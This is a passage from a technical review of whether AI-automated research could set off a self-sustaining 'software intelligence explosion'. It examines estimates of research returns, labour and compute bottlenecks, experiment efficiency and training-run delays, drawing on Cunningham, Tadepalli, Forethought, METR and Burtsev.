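The last row is a rough comparison because it sets a public scale against a private one. But an AECI point would have to be worth only a quarter of an ECI point to close the gap, and the two indices rose at similar rates before the acceleration. Counting only the year to October 2026 also makes the loop look stronger, because AI was already helping before that year. Cotra's uplift comes to about 4% per point when spread over 29 points, which makes the product of the three terms about 0.26.

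The loop may have strengthened during the year, which an average could hide. With labour at half weight, reaching the threshold requires the labour uplift to double every 2.25 points, or every four weeks at 29 points a year. In surveys, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about fourfold in March 2026 and 12-fold in October, which is one doubling every four to five months. The two surveys used different questions and models, but their errors would have to be very large for the true doubling time to be four weeks.

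A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress permanently. Let $g_0$ be the growth of research effort from new staff and chips, and $g_T$ the growth of training compute. If the three terms stay constant, algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate of

$$g_A=\frac{r\,(g_0+uc\,g_T)}{1-ruc}$$

Suppose the return is 1, research effort would triple each year without AI, and training compute grows 3.3-fold. With $uc$ at 0.26, algorithmic progress settles at about 1.7 times its old speed and AI progress as a whole at about 1.3 times. That is well short of the doubling METR found. If Cotra's uplift is right and the loop gets no stronger, much of the present speed-up would fade as discoveries became harder. The formula stops working as $ruc$ approaches 1, because the denominator goes to zero and growth no longer settles at a steady rate.

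### Davidson's update

Davidson draws a more optimistic conclusion from the METR assessment than this arithmetic suggests, though he doesn't assign numbers to the loop. He divides the loop into three stages and asks how the evidence should change estimates of each.

He thinks higher ECI increases research labour much more than he used to believe. If METR is right, quality-adjusted labour rose very quickly. He would have expected two years' worth of ECI progress to add much less.

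The estimate of how much extra labour adds to total research effort rises only slightly. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, so extra labour can clearly help without faster growth in compute. This is evidence against the most extreme compute bottleneck, but it doesn't rule out the more moderate one that Davidson finds plausible, in which a shortage of compute limits progress only once progress is several times faster than now. METR expected no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident.

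Davidson also slightly raises his estimate of how much research effort increases ECI, because he thinks AI became easier to improve. In the three-part condition, that would mean a higher return to research.

If AI added little research labour, something else must explain why progress sped up. Unless hiring or experiment compute also accelerated, each unit of research must now produce more progress. That would still support the case for a stronger loop, but at a different stage. The gain may be less lasting, though, because an easier period of research, such as the first years of large-scale reinforcement learning, may run out, while AI's contribution to labour can grow with each model.

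Davidson's moderate overall update is compatible with a product far below 1 today, because the labour uplift can be much stronger than he expected and still fall short of what the loop requires while people and experiments remain a large part of research.

### Estimates of the return to research

Economists estimated the return for software before AI did much of the research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) put it at 0.83 for computer chess, with a confidence interval from about 0.53 to 1.12. At 0.83, even fully automated research on chess programs would slow down. Later estimates for AI were higher. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) put the return at 1.2 for computer vision. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) put it at 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language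 models.

Each estimate implies a different threshold for the response of research effort to capability, if the capability response stays at 6.5.

| Estimate | Field | Return (range) | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 19% |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 13% |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 12% |
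| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 8% |
| Eth and Davidson | several | 1–4 | 4–15% |

If the return equals the language-model estimate, the engineers' 9% per point would be just enough, before allowing for experiment compute. If the return is at the top of Eth and Davidson's range, even Cotra's uplift spread over 29 points would be almost exactly at the threshold. The conclusion that the loop is too weak today therefore depends on the return being near 1.

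Much of the disagreement is about whom to count as a researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses staff at frontier companies, whose numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. Dividing Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth by the frontier companies' staff growth gives a return of about 1.1, while using the sector's staff growth gives about 4.4. Frontier staff growth is the better choice if companies rely mostly on their own discoveries, but they also use methods that others have published. Adding experiment compute to the research input lowers the return to about 0.8.

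### Why steady growth can mislead

All of these estimates rely on growth having been roughly steady. Cunningham and colleagues note that the ratio $g_A/g_R$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, equals the return only when the growth rate of efficiency is constant. In general, Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{d\ln g_A}{dt}=\lambda g_R-\beta g_A$$

If $g_A$ isn't changing, the left side is zero and the ratio equals $\lambda/\beta$. If research effort suddenly starts growing faster, efficiency growth takes time to catch up, and the ratio underestimates the return. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the true return is 1, and effort goes from tripling each year to growing ninefold each year. The measured ratio falls to 0.5 at once, recovers to 0.75 after six months and reaches 0.9 after a year. An economist who measured it soon after the change would conclude that the loop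 was too weak to sustain itself after full automation, when it was exactly on the borderline.

Leaving AI out of the research effort causes the opposite error. Suppose staff and chips triple each year and AI contributes another threefold increase, so effort grows ninefold a year. With a return of 1, efficiency eventually grows ninefold a year too. Comparing that growth with the growth in staff and chips alone gives a return of 2, because it attributes the gains from AI's work to staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI's computing out of their figure for effort because it was probably small until coding agents arrived. That is reasonable for the 2024 data they use, but would be a serious omission now.

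Steady growth also doesn't reveal how strongly progress reacts to a sudden change in research effort. The return is the same whether $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1 or both 0.5, so the historical ratio can't be used to distinguish the two cases. If automation raised research effort tenfold overnight, progress would become ten times as fast in the first case and only 3.2 times as fast in the second. The second speed-up would fade more slowly, because discoveries would also get harder more slowly. Two companies with the same measured return could therefore progress at very different rates in their first year of automated research.

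### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

Like Chan and colleagues, Tadepalli doubts that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, an assumption implied by using a single number for research effort. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. In this model, doing an already automated task better also counts as efficiency.

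Let $L$ be the number of human researchers and $X$ the number that AI is equivalent to on the tasks it can do. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks AI can do, and let $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measure how far extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Research capacity can't exceed either of two limits:

$$R\le L+X\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\le\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

If AI learns to do more tasks but its efficiency stops improving, the same chips have to cover more of the work, and total capacity stays below $L+X$. A company with 1,000 people and AI equivalent to another 1,000 can never do the work of more than 2,000 people, even if its AI can do every task. If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the share of tasks left to people becomes the limit. When $\sigma$ is 0, this is Amdahl's law, and a company whose AI does 90% of the tasks gets at most a tenfold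 speed-up.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to outrun rising difficulty. Let $g_\nu$ be the growth rate of efficiency and $g_\alpha$ the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. Tadepalli derives the conditions

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}>1$$

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates $g_\alpha$ from METR's time horizons. The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. To estimate how much working time goes into tasks of each length, Tadepalli fits a curve to the human times for METR's tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Software improvements account for 46% of the horizon's growth, and only that part counts towards a software intelligence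 explosion.

The central estimate of $r_C$ is 3.45, well above 1, but the evidence for it is weak. The curve depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. METR's tidy tasks also leave out much of the work people would still do in a nearly automated company. The value of $\sigma$, 0.61, comes from a model of the wider economy because nobody has estimated it for AI research. When AI does 90% of the tasks, the maximum speed-up is about 370-fold with this value but only tenfold with $\sigma = 0$. Setting $\sigma$ to 0 still leaves $r_C$ at about 1.35 if the other inputs keep their central values. The capability condition fails mainly when several assumptions are wrong together.

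Efficiency is much closer to the borderline, with $r_E$ at 1.07. The most relevant measure is how much computing it takes to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. According to one estimate, better algorithms cut this amount 3.2-fold a year among models with downloadable weights. That estimate covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the rest among three estimates based on training. Two of these are similar to the first estimate, and the third is about ten times lower. Leaving out the lowest estimate would raise $r_E$ to about 1.26.

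To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges reflect noisy data from different periods rather than a considered judgement of how likely each value is.

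The result is more useful for showing what to measure. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Companies could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing how quickly the cost of running their models at a fixed level of performance is falling.

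Experiments with current agents support the idea that efficiency alone isn't enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which METR researchers let an agent spend increasing amounts on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 of labour for each further 1%. Cheaper agents would have reached the same plateau sooner but not got much past it.

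Tadepalli's near-even result is compatible with the finding that today's loop is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues test whether another point of capability now adds enough research to sustain acceleration. Tadepalli's conditions describe long-run growth, after AI has taken over an ever larger share of the tasks, and progress could slow for some time before then. The returns in the two approaches are also close, at 1 and 1.07.

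The model leaves out some ways the loop could be stronger. People always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens after full automation. It counts research taste far better than any person's only as higher efficiency on one task, although such taste might improve every project in the company. The model also leaves out something that could weaken the loop, because it includes computing power for running AI researchers but not for their experiments. If the experiments need chips that better software can't replace, progress could slow down even if both conditions hold.

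## Whether software can advance faster than computing power

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it and compare that model with one trained the old way. Every comparison uses computing power. Some are cheap, but METR (2026) points out that the effect of a new pretraining method on a frontier model may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on training. When METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its set-up wasted compute.

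A software intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers without adding chips. If a company went from 1,000 researchers to a million AI researchers overnight, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Suppose testing an idea takes one day of a researcher's time and 100 hours on a chip. A company with ten researchers and 1,000 chip-hours a day can test ten ideas a day. With 100 researchers it can still test only ten, because the chips are already fully used. In this example, labour and compute are strict complements.

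Researchers with more time can also plan their experiments better, so they need less compute. Cotra's equal weighting of labour and compute, $L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$, allows for this. With the same compute, ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast, and 100 times the labour makes it ten times as fast. Each further gain takes more labour than the last, but research speed has no upper limit.

Economists cover the whole range with one formula. Let $L$ be labour and $K$ experiment compute, each equal to 1 today, and let $Y$ be the speed of research:

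$$Y=\left[\tfrac12 K^{\rho}+\tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. It is 0 for strict complements and 1 in Cotra's case, where the formula becomes $L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$. The table holds compute fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
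|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

The results in the rows from 0.5 to 1 are fairly close with ten times the labour but far apart with 1,000 times, so a modest speed-up today is weak evidence of what a much larger workforce could achieve.

An elasticity below 1 also makes a self-sustaining acceleration very unlikely. Once research reaches the ceiling, more AI labour no longer helps, while discoveries keep getting harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that growth could then explode only if each discovery made later ones easier. In that case a fixed staff of humans could cause an explosion without any AI. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is a return to research greater than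 1. If it is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1.

### Evidence from company spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies responded to prices. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace labour, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute should lead companies to use over 1% more compute per researcher. With $H$ for the number of staff, $w$ for their pay and $r$ for the price of compute, the relationship is

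$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, pay from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They assumed that AI did no research before 2025. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes.

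They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which makes the relevant input research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run. Frontier runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even as each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't replace the experiments with people. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from strict complementarity.

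The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the very close fit (an $R^2$ of 0.98) is only weak evidence that the equation is right. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

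Better figures on research compute have come out since. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion R&D compute budget in 2024, compared with 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. A single video model accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share.

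The remainder paid for experiments at various scales, but also for synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and people stop to find out why. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

Spending on this scale suggests that compute matters a great deal to research, but it doesn't show whether there is a ceiling. A company could spend two thirds of its research budget on compute whether the elasticity was 0 or 1. Distinguishing the two requires seeing whether the share changes when prices or quantities do.

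Even without a ceiling, a large weight on compute weakens the research loop. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes up about two thirds of research spending, which leaves labour with a weight of one third. Ten times the labour then makes research only 2.2 times as fast, and the return to research must exceed 3, instead of 1, for automated research to sustain itself. Their estimate of the return for language models, 1.89, is below that threshold, though the top of its range, 3.21, would just exceed it.

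### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A lack of training compute can also slow software progress. Some of the best algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so a company that can't make its runs bigger gains less from them.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each one saved, which in most cases was less than half. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining all the changes in one model produced only a 7.9-fold improvement because the gains partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data,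 the total was less than 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach modest performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend gives a gain of about 350-fold at $10^{22}$ operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but well below the largest runs. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which also matters more in larger runs, adds a factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, with these two changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of $10^{16}$ operations, about a millionth as large, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold.

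Measured efficiency can grow even when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose a company adopts a design that halves the compute a Transformer needs at any scale, and afterwards only builds bigger models. Its algorithms remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, but they improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because LSTMs become relatively less efficient as training runs grow. Estimates of the return to research are therefore too high if they attribute all such growth to research.

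In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what this could mean for automated research. The usual assumption is that capability $C$ equals algorithmic quality $A$ times training compute $T$. They replace it with

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

Better algorithms now help only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them.

| Algorithms ($A$) | Training compute ($T$) | Capability if $C=A\times T$ | Capability if $C=\min(A,T)\times T$ |
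|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

If automated researchers improve the algorithms from 100 to 1,000, capability doesn't rise until the company gets more compute. Doubling the compute then quadruples capability. Someone looking back on a period of growing compute could easily miss this limit. As long as the algorithms are ahead of the compute, capability is $T^2$, where $T$ is compute. The usual way to estimate algorithmic progress is to divide capability by compute, which here leaves $T$, so algorithms appear to improve exactly as fast as compute grows.

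Good algorithms are also harder to recognise if they help only at large scale. Researchers who can do only small runs will probably discard them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow both the discovery of better algorithms and the gains from using them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software explosion, so their model isn't evidence against one.

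The measurements have serious limits. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny number compared with frontier models, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The study also covers only the period before companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which may depend on scale differently.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. With compute fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as many academic labs already do. Epoch AI notes that having less compute pushes companies towards efficiency, and cites two DeepSeek methods, MLA and GRPO, as examples. But DeepSeek's compute was limited rather than fixed, and nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

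### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research is probably higher than the elasticity between labour and capital in most of the economy. Estimates from other industries imply that unlimited labour could make research between 2 and 100 times faster. The US manufacturing estimate of about 0.7 implies a limit of roughly six times. Forethought finds any limit below ten implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, design better ones, stop failures early and tune every piece of code, while a washing-machine factory has no equivalent options. The industrial estimates also come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion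 would change it by many factors of ten.

Gains from more efficient code have the clearest limit. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining in final training runs uses 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed. Perfect code could therefore make such runs about three to seven times as fast, but this would be a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning has more room for improvement because it uses chips less efficiently.

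The case for smaller experiments is harder to judge. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments, which is true for models of a given ability. But if each experiment near the frontier takes a fixed share of a company's chips, say a tenth, the company can't run any more of them. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade. The number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen as a result, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but weaker evidence about what would happen if compute were fixed, because staff numbers rose over the same decade and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, larger runs themselves produced much of the measured progress.

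Whether software can outpace computing power depends on whether AI gets better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include a term for this in their model. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run as from the frontier run itself, the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, because it raises the limit that computing power places on software progress only once. If AI kept reducing the size of experiment needed, that limit would keep rising. Some ideas do transfer from small runs to large ones, as Muon did when it spread from a small language model to much larger ones. But small runs can badly underestimate other ideas, such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

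The best recent evidence on choosing experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). Each model tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each of the eight research tasks had a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and kept the best expert result on each. A model that matched that result in half the chip time got a compute multiplier of two.

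Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate of about 16-fold a year. If that rate carried over to frontier research, better choices would increase effective experiment compute much faster than growth in chips, which is 3.3-fold a year.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would. The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed in reaching a good result has improved much faster than the quality of their final results. The tasks also had quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified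 contained a truly new component, but none of the human ones did either.

One part of the study measured more directly how well thinking substitutes for compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and to set conditions for abandoning a run. The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53% and seemed to make the model 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain.

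Forethought concludes that limited compute is unlikely to stop an explosion early but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that better software could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. It calls these numbers very tentative, and they predate both TasteVal and Gundlach and colleagues' findings.

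### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would help resolve the question and that further analysis of historical data won't add much. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the algorithms. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made almost as much progress, compute would be only a weak bottleneck. Another test would take methods that work in small training runs and try them in steadily larger ones. They also want to separate gains due to better data from gains due to better algorithms, because they think a software explosion is less likely if most progress comes from data.

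A full trial would vary labour as well as compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign amounts of both to their teams, but acknowledge that this would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of people would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but companies could collect them quickly.

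As of December 2026, no company appears to have published a randomised trial of this kind, although researchers have built some of the tools. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an AI research agent has a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. This is the comparison Ho and Whitfill want, but with agents instead of people.

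METR's agents provide partial evidence. Their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, even though they had continuous access to four machines with H100 chips. METR expects that a more efficient set-up would make the runs cheaper but probably wouldn't increase the largest improvement the agents found. On that problem, the agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute. A better agent might reach the point where chips are the limit, so the result could change with each generation of agents.

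The small model in that test trains in under two minutes. Testing whether an algorithm still helps at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run, and Ho and Whitfill note that only a few organisations can afford one.

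## How short the interval between model generations can become

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a frontier-sized training run took about three months, at a time when frontier models came out one to two years apart. Generations now follow each other faster. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, a 20-point step takes about eight months, half as long as before. Releases are more frequent than that, sometimes only two and a half months apart. The three-month estimate dates from March 2025 and may now be too high or too low, since companies have disclosed little about how long their training runs take.

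Automated research could shorten the interval much further, but it won't shorten every part of it equally.

### From an idea to a working model

Each generation starts with research, in which people and AI agents look for better methods and test them. The company then pretrains a model with those methods, trains it further on instructions and scored tasks, tests it and gives its own staff access. The new model starts to help with research only at that last step. Public release can come months later without slowing the research, because the company's researchers can already use the model.

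AI can probably shorten the research stage the most, although experiments still need chips. Staff can get access to a finished model quickly unless someone imposes a delay.

The length of pretraining depends on the size of the run and the speed of the chips:

$$\text{length of run}=\frac{\text{calculations needed}}{\text{calculations per day}}$$

A training run of $10^{26}$ operations takes 100 days on chips that perform $10^{24}$ a day. Better algorithms shorten the run by reducing the number of operations needed. More chips also shorten it, but only up to a point, because some training steps have to be done in sequence.

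Further training is harder to shorten. In reinforcement learning, a model gets its reward only after it finishes an attempt, so if an attempt takes a day, each round of training takes at least a day. People also supply some of the training material. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* describes companies paying experts to demonstrate tasks and asking models to reproduce software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to make better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

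Testing may take longer as models improve. Some problems appear only during long tasks, through a model's memory, or when many copies work together, so a short test can miss them. For this reason, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum testing period that would start at ten days and could rise to 90. A company can do some of the testing during training by using checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through the run, but this saves time only if the results also hold for the finished model.

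### Adding up the intervals

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. The intervals form a geometric series:

$$12+8.4+5.9+4.1+\dots=\frac{12}{1-0.7}=40\text{ months}$$

All the later generations, however many there are, fit within 40 months. The intervals can't literally keep shrinking this way, since the 20th would last about ten hours. If no interval can be shorter than three months, the shrinking ends with the fifth generation, which would otherwise have taken 2.9 months.

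| Generations | No minimum | One-month minimum | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 months | 33 months | 33 months |
| 10 | 39 months | 40 months | 48 months |
| 20 | 40 months | 50 months | 78 months |
| 40 | 40 months | 70 months | 138 months |

For the first five generations the minimum interval makes almost no difference, so we can't tell from early progress whether one exists. After that, the pace stays constant at four generations a year. At 20 points per generation, capability would still rise by 80 points a year, nearly three times Anthropic's recent rate.

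In the table, research on the next model is assumed to continue while the current one trains. If research had to wait for training to finish, each generation would take its research time plus three months of training. With nine months of research for the first generation and 30% less for each generation than for the one before, ten generations would take about 59 months.

A minimum length for training runs does not quite set a minimum length for generations, because a single run could deliver two generations' worth of progress if research had advanced far enough since the last run. Companies can also overlap runs. If each run took three months, starting one every month would still produce a new model every month, though the chips would be divided among three runs and each model would contain only what the company knew three months earlier. Slow training therefore limits how quickly a discovery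 can improve the AI that makes the next discovery, and it limits the number or size of releases only indirectly.

### Training each model from scratch

Forethought's retraining analysis examined whether this delay would prevent a software intelligence explosion. It started from a very rough estimate that, after full automation, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

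To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve its training time. Forethought argues that it can do so by using one doubling of software efficiency to train an equally smart model with half the compute, which takes half as long, instead of training a smarter one. The pace then doubles every six doublings of software efficiency instead of every five, because the sixth shortens training without adding capability. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer.

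Retraining has a much larger effect if progress would otherwise have accelerated extremely fast. If a single doubling of software were otherwise enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings, an increase of 100%.

Forethought also simulated the explosion itself and got much longer delays. In the simulation, a company has just used $10^{29}$ operations to train an AI that can fully automate AI research. It then uses half its compute to find better algorithms and half to train the model further. In a second version, every discovery improves the AI immediately and all the compute goes to research. The table shows how long each version takes to reach infinite capability, which stands for whatever limit progress would hit in reality.

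| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |

The fastest case also assumes that software would double every two weeks at the start, even if the AI workforce never improved. In the other two cases, that first doubling takes more than a month.

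Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long in the simulation, but only 20% longer in the first analysis. They differ because the simulation starts with software already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, while the latest training run still took 100 or 30 days. The first analysis assumes that the company has been shortening its runs as research sped up. Retraining is thus a serious obstacle if full automation comes as a surprise, but a small one if it comes gradually. METR's finding that Anthropic had already doubled its pace, well before full automation, favours the gradual version. The evidence would be stronger if people outside the company knew whether its training runs had become shorter.

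Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs shrink to a month or less beforehand, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. Such improvements include better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a finished model. The simulation with retraining leaves them out, so the progress it simulates is too slow.

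The analysis may overstate the pace in other respects. It assumes that the company keeps adding training to the same model, so the original 100 days of work are never lost, whereas a new design would have to start from nothing. The comparison also reflects a difference in compute, since the version with retraining has only half as much for research. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note and says it has less confidence in it than in its other work.

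### What a delay does to the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies the same problem without separating the stages. The model has a single delay, $\tau$, between an improvement in AI and its return as faster research. It also has a reproduction number, $R$, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

$$R=\frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here $g$ is how much a small gain in capability raises the productivity of later research, after losses in testing and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how much harder research becomes as capability rises. A small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if $R$ is above 1, but the effect fades if $R$ is below 1. This threshold is closely related to the three-part condition of Cunningham and colleagues.

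The delay doesn't appear in the formula for $R$. In this model, slower training or testing can't turn a self-amplifying loop into a fading one, and faster training can't do the reverse. The delay matters for speed. However fast the research becomes, an extra gain can't grow at a rate higher than

$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

It therefore multiplies by $R$ at most once per delay. With an $R$ of 2 and a delay of six months, it takes at least six months to double, no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. Cutting the delay to three months would cut that minimum to three months. Burtsev assumes six months as a plausible delay and does not measure it.

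When $R$ is only slightly above 1, the growth is far slower than this limit. Burtsev gives an approximation, in which $v$ is the current speed of progress:

$$\text{growth rate}\approx\frac{v\sigma(R-1)}{1+v\sigma R\tau}$$

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year and each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard, so that $v\sigma$ is about 1.1 a year. With an $R$ of 1.1 and a half-year delay, an extra gain takes about ten years to double, compared with about six without the delay. A loop could therefore cross the threshold for self-amplification years before the difference became visible on a trend line.

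In Burtsev's simulations, AI can move from one level of capability to the next in less time than the delay in the research loop. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence, or AGI, halfway between today's AI and the highest capability that current methods allow, and superintelligence at 80% of the way. Without any research loop, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure Burtsev took from expert surveys, and superintelligence 72 years later. With the strongest loop, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months after that. This gap is slightly shorter than the loop's delay, so all of the progress between the two levels comes from research by AI that was not yet AGI.

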